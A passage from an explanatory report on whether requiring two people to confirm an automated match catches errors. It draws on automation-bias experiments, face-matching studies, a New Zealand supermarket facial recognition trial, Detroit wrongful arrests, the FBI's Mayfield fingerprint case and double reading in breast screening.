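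Automation bias can occur even when people look at the evidence. Skitka considered the possibility that they see contrary evidence but give it too little weight. The Berlin experiments counted clicks, so they could not detect this. A second guard might study both photographs carefully but still confirm the wrong man because they assume the system knows better.

### Feedback on each person's own checks

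If people loaf because nobody can tell what each of them did, measuring each person separately should help. Manzey and colleagues told one group that the experimenters would track each partner's monitoring and report it back afterwards, and this reduced the loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected such feedback checked about as much, and found about as many failures, as people working alone, and pairs of them did better than one person. They were due to get the feedback only after the experiment, so expecting it must have been enough. We don't know whether this would still work over a year, especially if the feedback turned out to be rare or bland.

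Giving people responsibility doesn't necessarily make them feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots more accountable for how they used automation, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by comparing pilots afterwards, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

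Being watched by a colleague may have a similar effect to feedback. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote code with an AI assistant, either alone or with a human partner. They felt most responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when the partners shared one assistant and could see each other's requests to it. People with a partner also used a smaller proportion of AI-written code. One participant said that being watched would discourage copying and pasting without understanding. But writing a program together gives each person more to contribute than approving an answer does, and using less AI code doesn't necessarily mean catching more of the AI's errors.

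To give individual feedback, the employer would need some matches with known answers. The logs that the AI Act requires show who confirmed a match, but not whether that person was right.

### Blind and primed checks

In most of these experiments the partners worked at the same time, but dual confirmation often happens in sequence. Cymek's 2024 paper tested sequential checking with a task resembling breast cancer screening. Participants looked for a letter E hidden in blurred, grainy images, some of which contained a misleading F. They had to move a sharpening tool over each image, and its movements showed where they looked and for how long. One image in ten contained an E.

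In the blind version, with 60 participants, Cymek found no loafing. People who believed they were the first or second inspector searched for about as long as people working alone. A solo inspector found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, close to the 73% expected from the partners' individual results if their misses were independent. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging three per pair over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for a solo inspector.

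In the primed version, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed were a colleague's. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and absent for the last quarter, as if the colleague had become tired or distracted. The second inspectors then had to find nine targets unaided. Over the whole session, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. Solo inspectors spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. Priming may have made the first inspectors more careful, because they knew that someone would see their work, as much as it made the second inspectors less careful.

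The second inspectors found 34% of the nine unmarked targets, and solo inspectors found 36%. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, pairs found 67%, about the same as in the blind version. This does not quite show that priming is harmless, because the second inspectors saw scripted marks, not those of the people Cymek paired them with. The combined figure therefore leaves out any effect a real partner's marks would have had.

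Priming did more harm when people were busier. Cymek also describes two earlier experiments in the simulated chemical plant, where participants had other tasks to do at the same time. Second inspectors checked much less if they could see a very reliable partner's ratings, but not if they checked blind. Even the primed pairs found more defects than one person did. The work of a guard who confirms matches while answering the radio is more like these experiments than the quiet search for letters.

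Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. People also did better when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, which is mildly encouraging for comparing faces. The experiment did not compare either kind of pair with a single checker.

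### Groups that discuss the AI's advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that people who discussed a decision trusted bad recommendations more than people who decided alone. They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with the help of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used. Some people decided alone, while others formed groups of two or three and had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

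When COMPAS was wrong, individuals gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time and groups 68%. Groups also followed the program more often when it was right, so their overall accuracy was about the same, at 58% against 55%. Judging by the chat logs, one reason may be that some groups used the program to settle arguments. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

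Under dual confirmation, where either person can veto, that disagreement would have blocked the answer. If two of the individuals had judged each case separately and both had to confirm the program's answer, only about 28% of the wrong answers would have got through, assuming their errors were independent. But the rule would not have been useful with people who could barely judge the task. Individuals also rejected 37% of the correct answers, so requiring two confirmations would have blocked about 60% of those.

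Chiang and colleagues required their groups to reach a consensus, but the AI Act does not. A stadium that told two guards to talk until they agreed would recreate the problem. The system's match would be the only answer they had at the start, and accepting it would be the easiest way to finish.

Agreement can mislead people even when it comes from machines. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with advice from two AI systems. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. When a team was wrong and one system agreed with it, the team failed to take correct advice in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% overall. Seeing that a first guard has approved the machine's match might similarly persuade a second guard, though the experiment did not test that.

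### Students and trained staff

Professionals have more practice than students earning €20 or course credit, and they have reputations and jobs to protect, so they could be more careful. But they also have months to learn that the system is usually right and that a particular colleague rarely misses anything, which could make them less careful. An hour in a laboratory is too short for much of that learning, so the experiments could underestimate loafing at work as easily as overestimate it.

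The same doubt applies to research on AI advice in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that studies of lay people and online workers may not represent the people who will use these systems. Many of the studies also simulate the AI.

In studies of professionals, expertise has not offered much protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutoring decisions made by experienced tutors and by people recruited online. AI advice improved performance overall, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark and varied whether the mark seemed to come from a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300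 teachers took part, and they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it.

Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment with 52 people recruited online, those who faced higher stakes relied on wrong AI advice more than those who faced low ones. The sample was small and the stakes were experimental, so this is weak evidence that a police officer would do the same before an arrest. These experiments give reason to expect automation bias among trained staff, but they tested people one at a time, so they cannot show whether two professionals would each check less carefully when they share the task.

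## Do two people catch a face recognition system's false matches?

Two people usually judge a face match better than one, but they still confirm some false matches, especially when they already know the system's answer. Comparing strangers' faces is harder than it seems, and neither experience nor a short training course makes most people good at it. During the New Zealand supermarket trial, staff approached nine misidentified people, even though two employees had to verify every match. Detroit police arrested an innocent woman while their policy required a second examiner.

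### How well one person compares faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney Passport Office. Each student walked up and presented a numbered card, which brought up a photograph on the officer's laptop. The photograph showed either the student or the most similar-looking other student the researchers could find. Officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

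If two such officers both had to confirm, and their errors were independent, they would accept about 2% of the wrong photographs and reject about 12% of the right ones. But the test was easier than real work, because the photographs were only days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small, varied group of students.

Older photographs caused many more false vetoes. In a second test, passport officers and students compared new photographs with ones that were two years old or came from official identity documents. Overall, they accepted about 11% of the pairs that showed different people and rejected 29% of the pairs that showed the same person. At those rates, requiring two independent checkers to agree would cut false matches to about 1% but reject about half of the true matches. If a stadium searches old database photographs, its two guards might let off as many fighters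 as they ban.

The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, and nearly all had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, while the general public averages 81%. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

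Officers' accuracy varied widely. Some made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. Under a veto rule, pairing a near-perfect officer with a poor one gains little, because the good officer already catches almost every false match and the poor one mostly adds false vetoes. Choosing staff by test scores could therefore help more than adding a second person of average ability.

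### Choosing from a list of candidates

Many systems return a list of possible matches and leave a person to choose. Choosing from such a list is harder than checking a random pair of faces, because the software has searched for the faces most like the one in the photograph. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists from software that Australian passport staff used to look for fraud. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph and eight candidates from a database of more than a million. They had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or answer that nobody matched. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

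| Who reviewed the lists | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day at work, yet did no better than untrained people. The examiners did better, mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. They are well suited to dual confirmation because they made fewer of these errors while being only as likely as anyone else to answer that nobody matched when the applicant was in the list. With only seven examiners, though, the experiment could not show whether training or natural ability explained their better results.

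If two people search the same list blind, they may choose different wrong faces, which can't happen with a single pair of photographs. Their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. The organisation loses this benefit if the first person sends only their chosen face to the second, who then has to answer yes or no about a lookalike, knowing that a colleague has already chosen it.

People may also perform worse at work than they did in the experiment. Half of its lists contained the applicant, whereas by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. White and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people detect a smaller share of mismatched faces when mismatches are rare, and they expect the same problem in real fraud checks.

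### Averaging two judgements or discussing them

Researchers have tested two ways of combining people's judgements. One is to average ratings that people give without seeing each other's answers. In *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* (2013), White, Burton and colleagues found that these averages were more accurate than individual judgements. The other is to have people discuss the faces and decide together. In *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015), Dowsett and Burton found that pairs who did this did better than individuals, and that the weaker partner also did better when working alone afterwards.

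Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compared discussion in pairs with averaging two separate ratings in *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification*. Both improved accuracy, but discussion did no better than averaging. An organisation that keeps its checkers apart therefore shouldn't expect to lose accuracy, and it gets a record of what each person thought. The more accurate partner's decision predicted how well a discussing pair would do. Unlike the groups who used COMPAS to predict reoffending, these pairs had no machine's answer to fall back on when they disagreed.

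Trained people also benefit from averaging. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to several groups, including 57 forensic facial examiners. Participants rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Each participant's score was the chance that they would rate a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68 and the best of four algorithms 0.96.

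Averaging examiners' ratings improved accuracy and reduced the difference between strong and weak examiners. But combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's worked better than combining two examiners' ratings. An organisation with a good algorithm might therefore gain more by combining the algorithm's score with one person's judgement than by hiring a second person. Unlike a shop guard, however, the examiners made their ratings without seeing the algorithm's and had months to complete the test.

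Dual confirmation also combines judgements differently from averaging. Suppose guards rate a match from −3, certainly different people, to +3, certainly the same person. If one guard gives +3 and the other −1, the average is +1 and the match passes, but it fails under dual confirmation because both guards must accept it. Averaging can save a correct match that one guard slightly doubts, but it can also pass a false match when one guard is overconfident and the other has doubts. We therefore can't work out from the gains in these experiments exactly how many false matches two separate confirmations would stop.

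### When the checkers know the system's answer

People who know what a system decided tend to move towards its answer. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, as they would be with a good system. In all three experiments, people judged the faces less accurately when the label was wrong.

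In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) investigated why this happens. Their 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were, in some cases after seeing a decision that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Seeing a decision moved ratings by a full step on the response scale, but people could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as they could without one. They were still looking at the faces, but the decision had changed how much likeness they needed to see before calling two faces a match.

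A standard model of such judgements shows how much this could matter. In the model, a checker's impression of how alike two faces are varies from pair to pair, and the checker confirms a match when that impression passes a threshold. Suppose a "same person" label lowered the Sydney officers' threshold by half a standard deviation. They would accept about 28% of wrong photographs instead of 14%, and reject about 2% of right ones instead of 6%. Two officers with otherwise independent errors would then both accept about 8% of the wrong photographs, compared with 2% without the label. The half standard deviation is only an illustration, but the experiment supports a shift in that direction.

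The effect was the same whether volunteers thought the decision came from a computer or a person, even though they trusted people less than computers to match faces. This is the closest evidence on primed checks of face matches. It suggests that the first guard's tick can push the second guard towards a false match even if the second guard studies both photographs carefully, so recording how long each guard looks would not reveal the problem.

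Seeing a good system's answer can still improve people's accuracy. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments with simulated systems that were more than 90% accurate. People who saw the system's decisions improved their overall accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a large effect, but remained less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people judge correctly without help.

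Even if two guards at the stadium or in a shop check the faces without seeing each other's answers, both know that the system has flagged a match, so both would probably accept a weaker resemblance than they would have without it.

### Nine wrong people in New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, tested face recognition in 25 shops from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Cameras compared customers' faces with each shop's watchlist of past offenders and their accomplices. When the system found a match, it alerted staff, and two trained people had to verify the match before anyone acted. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the system made nearly 226 million scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them.

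Staff approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports that the company's evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, attributed all nine mistakes to failures in the human process. That explanation is only half right, because the system must have made a false match for staff to approach an innocent person in response to an alert. The human process then failed to stop the mistake.

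About half of the alerts led to an approach. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reports 875 approaches and, from an early count of five errors, calculates that 1 in 175 was a mistake. With the final count of nine, the rate was about 1 in 97. Both rates include only the mistakes that came to light. If every approach followed a confirmed match, staff confirmed more than 300 other matches without approaching anyone. Some of those customers could have been innocent people whom staff watched around the shop without telling them why.

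The figures do not show how many false matches the checkers stopped. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches, and only nine others got through, the checkers stopped about 98% of false matches. But staff may have rejected some correct matches, and some customers may have left before two people could verify the alert. The figures also combine the two people's work. To measure what the second person added, the company would need to know how often that person rejected a match the first had accepted, and who was right.

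It is also unclear whether the nine mistakes happened because two people wrongly agreed on a match or because staff skipped the check. Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the Commissioner's full report, which estimates up to 13 failures of verification. These include approaches staff made without two people verifying the match and cases in which staff later discovered they had the wrong person. Because the report counts both together, anywhere from zero to nine pairs could have wrongly agreed. If the nine mistaken approaches are among the 13, the other four were presumably skipped checks that led to no known mistake.

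Poor records add to the uncertainty. In 70 further cases, the notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In another 31, staff had clearly approached someone but had not recorded the match, and three more had unclear notes on both points. Sagen adds these 104 cases to the 13 and calls all 117 verification failures. This goes too far, since staff can make a proper check and forget to record it. Still, the company cannot use those records to show that two people verified the matches.

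One of the nine mistakes happened in Rotorua on 2 April 2024. Te Ani Solomon was shopping with her teenage son when two staff members told her that the shop had banned her. She told Te Ao Māori News (2024) that they insisted she leave even when she offered photo ID, and that she gave them three forms of ID. She saw a phone they had been looking at, which showed a picture of what appeared to be a Māori woman in a cap. In RNZ's *Supermarket facial recognition trial*, the shop said that its rules required two trained people to verify a match, but that its team "didn't err on the side of caution and got it wrong".

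The shop's explanation suggests bad judgement more than a skipped check, though it does not show that two people each compared the faces. The incident also shows a weakness in any rule that applies only before staff act. Once the two men had decided who Solomon was, they did not reconsider despite her identification. RNZ (2024) reported that she had taken her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal by December 2024.

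The privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, partly because of its safeguards. His office warned that the technology might be biased against Māori and Pacific people because developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, and called for human checks to reduce that risk. A second person only reduces it if the checkers don't share the system's bias. Earlier experiments had found that people make more mistakes with faces from ethnic groups other than their own, but in the Australian passport experiment, people did slightly better with non-white faces. White and colleagues suggest that the software may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants because the database was mostly white.

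A shop can also reduce how many false matches reach its staff. Foodstuffs raised the system's matching threshold from 90% to 93%, according to its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The threshold is a cut-off for the system's own score, so it does not mean 93% of alerts are correct. Two people must now also check each new watchlist entry, including the quality of the photograph. This could prevent mistakes that the later check would miss, because a blurred watchlist photograph makes the comparison harder for the system and both checkers.

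The company still has two people check every match, and its rules now state that staff must take no action unless both confirm it. The rules state the consequence of a refusal more clearly than Article 14(5) does. The company also records the checkers' names, but its steps for handling a match do not require the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer. The system deletes the customer's image at midnight and omits it from the record it sends to head office for audits. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor may be able to see who confirmed a match without being able to compare the faces again, unless the shop has kept the separate security footage.

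### A second examiner in Detroit

Detroit's police board approved a stricter face recognition policy in September 2019. The policy treats a match as a lead for detectives to investigate, and it requires a second examiner and a supervisor to review the first examiner's conclusion. In 2020, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said the software would misidentify people 95% to 97% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

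Detroit's best-known wrongful arrest doesn't test this policy, because the face recognition search behind it came before the city required two examiners. The Michigan State Police ran the search in March 2019, and Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours.

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff is a better test. In February 2023, when the policy had been in force for more than three years, officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A search had matched the suspect to her 2015 arrest photograph, which the victim then picked out of a lineup. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month. If the examiners followed the policy, two of them and a supervisor accepted a false match. Otherwise, this is another case of a skipped check. The police chief, James White, blamed poor investigative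 work rather than the software.

The software had selected Woodruff's photograph because it resembled the suspect. A witness trying to recognise the suspect in a lineup is likely to be drawn to the same resemblance, so the software, the examiners and the witness could all make the same mistake. The lineup must still have looked like strong additional evidence, since the victim had seen the carjacker in person.

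Detroit changed its rules again when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, officers can't arrest someone based solely on a face recognition match or on a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent evidence connecting the person to the crime. That requirement addresses the problem in Woodruff's case more directly than a third examiner would, because location records or fingerprints don't depend on how similar two people look.

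One known wrongful arrest under the 2019 policy does not show that the second examiner was useless, because examiners may have stopped many false matches before they led to an arrest. There is no comparable public count of those. A policy also does not guarantee that officers will look for other evidence. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post found that 15 American police departments had arrested people after face recognition matches without independent evidence linking those people to the crime.

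In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face recognition search, and the victim identified him from a set of photographs. He spent more than two days in jail. The New York Times reported that August that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone data placed him about 12 miles away. Another examiner who compared only the faces could easily have made the same mistake, but a detective who checked a different kind of evidence, such as his height, would have had good reason to stop.

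## Why did several experts confirm the same wrong fingerprint match?

In 2004, four experienced fingerprint examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. A computer had searched millions of prints for the closest resemblance, so all four were comparing unusually similar prints, and the later examiners knew that the FBI had already called it a match. In a later test of 169 examiners, no two made the same false match. A second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion should therefore catch most false matches, but is least likely to catch one in the rare case where the prints are so similar that almost any examiner could make the same mistake.

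### How the FBI matched Brandon Mayfield

The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of fingerprints to the FBI through Interpol. According to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006), FBI supervisor Terry Green marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag. A computer then compared their pattern with the prints in the FBI's databases, which covered more than 47 million people. Mayfield's print, on file from an arrest as a teenager, came fourth on a list of 20 candidates.

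Green showed the two prints to his unit chief, Michael Wieners, who thought the match looked good. Green then decided that Mayfield had left the print and stopped comparing it with the rest of the list. FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification, so Wieners chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience. Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match when he confirmed it on 19 March. Wieners also agreed, without doing a full examination himself. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger, which gave Wieners "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that that part came from a separate touch.

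Two other FBI examiners looked at the pair of prints informally, and both noticed differences. One decided that the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other did not believe there had been a separate touch and may have mentioned some concern to Green in passing. Because they weren't official verifiers, they didn't have to reach a conclusion, and nobody had to record their doubts.

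The Spanish police made their own comparison and reported a negative result on 13 April. The FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, and sent Wieners to Madrid to explain the match. The Spanish police agreed to look again.

On 6 May, after press leaks, the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness. In its affidavit, the FBI told the judge that the Spanish police's preliminary findings had differed, but that it believed the Spanish police "felt satisfied" with its identification after the meeting. It also said that both Massey and Wieners had verified the match.

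The court then appointed an independent expert, Kenneth Moses. Mayfield's lawyers had picked him from names the FBI laboratory recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The judge released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in jail, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

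### Why a large search finds lookalikes

Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's databases, so every candidate on Green's list was wrong. A search program still returns the closest prints it can find, and in a very large database, another person's print can be very similar to the one being searched.

Suppose, for illustration, that one finger in 100 million resembles a particular crime-scene print well enough to fool an expert. If detectives find an innocent suspect without searching a fingerprint database, the chance that one of that person's ten fingers is a lookalike is one in 10 million. The FBI's databases held about 470 million prints, so on average they would contain four or five lookalikes, and the search program would probably put them near the top of its list. The same reasoning applies to face recognition searches.

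The program also relied on some of the features that examiners use. It compared the positions and directions of the points where ridges end or split, but it didn't distinguish an ending from a split or follow a ridge from one point to another. A wrong candidate with a high score therefore already matches the crime-scene print in the positions of these points, and the examiner has to find the mistake in finer details, which a smudged print may not show.

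Ten points on the Madrid print matched both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. At some of these points, a ridge ended on one man's finger but split on the other's, and the print was too unclear for examiners to tell whether the ridge ended or split. Moses later said that he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight such points, and that this similarity moved him towards the FBI's conclusion.

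Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified examiners, told the Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time. All but one had started with a computer search. This fits the lookalike explanation, but how strongly it supports it depends on what share of correct identifications also started that way, which we don't know.

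Green made the resemblance look closer than it was. Five of the features he relied on matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and none of them was among the seven he had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. The Inspector General concluded that he had read them into blurred parts of the crime-scene print because Mayfield's finger had features there. A second examiner could easily do the same without knowing Green's answer, because any verifier has to look at Mayfield's print. Recording what is visible in the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's would address this problem more directly than hiding the first verdict.

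The order of a candidate list can also mislead examiners. In an experiment published in 2012, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and colleagues inserted 3,680 lists of 15 candidates into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one. Two checkers who see the list in the same order share this bias, so software should shuffle it separately for each.

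List order probably did not cause the Mayfield error, since Mayfield's print came fourth. The Inspector General also rejected the idea that Green trusted the computer too much, because Green had searched for at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match.

### What a blind second examiner would catch

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) measured how often examiners make mistakes and whether they make the same ones. The team, which included two FBI Laboratory researchers, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. In 224 of the 744, the prints came from different people. The researchers chose these from difficult comparisons produced by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people, so the test included the kind of lookalike that a large search finds.

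Examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 0.15%. An examiner working through a list of 20 wrong candidates has 20 chances to make a false match, so at the same rate for each candidate, about 3% of such lists would produce one. The real figure should be lower, because most candidates on a list are easier to reject than the pairs in the test.

No two examiners made the same false match. On five of the six pairs, a large majority of examiners correctly said the prints came from different fingers, and on the sixth, most could not decide. Ulery and colleagues concluded that blind verification should be highly effective against this type of error.

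That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary false matches, although it rests on only six of them. About 23 examiners saw each pair, and none of the roughly 130 other decisions on those six pairs repeated the error. If the errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat one about 0.15% of the time. But if the true rate were 1%, 130 decisions would still produce no repeats about a quarter of the time. The test therefore shows that a second examiner rarely repeats a false match, but not that the errors are independent.

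Examiners were much more likely to reject a correct match than to accept a wrong one. They wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers in 7.5% of the same-finger pairs they compared, and 85% of them did this at least once. The rate was 5.3% when the total included pairs with prints they judged too poor to compare. If these errors were independent, two examiners would both make one on about 0.3% of same-finger pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher figure, 0.85%, because some pairs misled many examiners. In one pair, a distorted print led 15 of 18 examiners to the wrong answer.

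Out of 1,000 pairs from the same finger, a first examiner would wrongly reject 53. A blind second examiner would repeat the mistake on eight or nine of those and catch the rest, about 84%. But a dual confirmation rule would catch none of them if it sent only the first examiner's matches to a second person. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.11 between the two examiners' wrong rejections, which is between the low and moderate levels in the nuclear engineers' table.

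The pessimistic reading is that prints like Mayfield's are too rare to turn up in such a test. If one search in 10,000 found one, the 224 pairs would probably include none, but a laboratory that ran 10,000 searches could expect one. The test is therefore compatible with the Mayfield case, because a few very hard cases can account for most of the errors that get past two people, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A blind second examiner should remove nearly all the mistakes that only one person would make, and the remaining false matches will mostly be between prints that look very similar.

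### Whether knowing the first verdict matters

After the Mayfield error, the FBI brought in a panel of seven outside experts, and several thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this. Massey had declined to be interviewed, and the rules had not required him to write down his reasons. The Office also gave weight to Moses reaching the same conclusion, since he had no colleagues at the FBI to please.

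Moses's agreement suggests that office pressure was not needed to produce the error, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because he too knew the FBI's answer before he examined the print. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. But the Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's answer, and they rejected it even after a detailed presentation.

It is more troubling that Wieners, an FBI unit chief since 2001, had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier in that time, though his unit had made thousands of identifications. In the test by Ulery and colleagues, 4.8% of decisions on same-finger pairs were something other than a match even though most other examiners had called a match. The test prints were deliberately challenging, but even a tenth of that rate would have produced about five refusals to confirm per thousand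 identifications. Verifiers sometimes talked to the first examiner, so they may have settled some differences informally. It is hard to believe that they were all judging independently.

If a verifier refused, a supervisor could choose another, and no policy required anyone to record the refusal. The wording of Article 14(5) also allows a verifier to be replaced and doesn't require a record of the refusal.

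Experiments have not shown that experts simply follow a colleague. In a 2009 study by Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim, fingerprint experts who learned someone else's conclusions before verifying comparisons reached fewer definite conclusions than experts who were told nothing, and also fewer wrong ones. One group believed the earlier conclusions came from an internationally known expert's own case. Seeing the first verdict seems to have made the experts more cautious. Laypeople who took a similar test were more strongly influenced.

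Experts may behave differently when they don't know they are being tested. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes how Dror and a British fingerprint examiner covertly gave five experts pairs of prints that the experts had matched in old cases, but with different information about the case. Most of them changed their minds. This is strong evidence that context affects experts, but the new context pushed them towards a false veto rather than a false match, because they had originally declared matches.

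The difficulty of the comparison may explain some of the conflict between these results. In *A Biased Opinion*, people compared fingerprints after seeing a fictitious DNA test result, and misleading results influenced them more when the prints were harder to compare. A verifier may therefore reject a colleague's mistake on an ordinary print but accept it when prints from different people look alike, which is when independent judgement matters most.

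People also find it hard to abandon their own conclusions. After the Spanish police identified Daoud, four FBI examiners with a combined 93 years of experience worked through the night but could not agree on whose print it was, and they declared it unusable. The Inspector General's three outside consultants later said that the match to Daoud was not difficult, and the FBI's own examiners also matched the print to him in June.

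### Blind verification since the Mayfield case

The Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI introduce procedures for blind verification and require examiners to document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's fingerprints. The FBI laboratory had already begun to revise its procedures, including its rules on documentation and verification.

Other laboratories seem to have been slow to adopt blind checks. In 2011, Ulery and colleagues wrote that laboratories did not generally verify decisions that two prints came from different people, and that blind verification was rarer still. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, which builds on a 2018 study, reports that laboratories did not consistently use any of the recommended remedies for contextual bias. OSAC (2025), a US body that develops forensic standards, was still asking for more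 research on how cognitive factors affect examiners. None of these sources gives the number of laboratories that use blind verification today.

One obstacle to blind checking is the extra work, because hiding the first examiner's name and answer isn't enough. If verifiers receive only prints that a colleague has matched, they know the first verdict before they open the file. Ulery and colleagues therefore say that verifiers should receive a mixture of cases, including some where the first examiner found no match or could not decide. A second guard at the stadium would likewise need to see some faces that the first guard had rejected as matches.

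Another method is an evidence line-up, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's and several from people known to be innocent. An examiner who picks one of the innocent people's prints has made a mistake. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that using line-ups only at the verification stage, which would save time, would be enough to reduce incorrect matches, though its experiments appear to rely on novices. A line-up might not have helped Mayfield, because his print would probably have stood out as the best match among a handful of ordinary ones. The other prints would need to be close lookalikes too.

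A blind verifier might have rejected the match to Mayfield, since two examiners noticed serious differences even in a brief look. But the FBI knew more than three weeks before it arrested him that the Spanish police did not accept the match, and it treated their disagreement as a misunderstanding to clear up. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out exactly why the Spanish examiners disagreed, then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to an answer.

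## What does double reading add in radiology?

When two people read the same breast X-rays, the second finds about one extra cancer for every 1,200 to 1,300 women screened, which is 10% to 13% more than the first finds alone. How the programme settles disagreements determines whether more healthy women have to come back for tests. In a Dutch region where either reader could call a woman back, the second reader caused more than six false alarms for each extra cancer found. In England, where a third reader or a group decides, the programme called back fewer women than the first reader alone would have.

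### From two readings to a recall

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. A reader, usually a radiologist or another trained specialist, checks the images for signs of cancer and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. In double reading, a second reader checks the same images and also decides whether to recall her. Each reading takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019).

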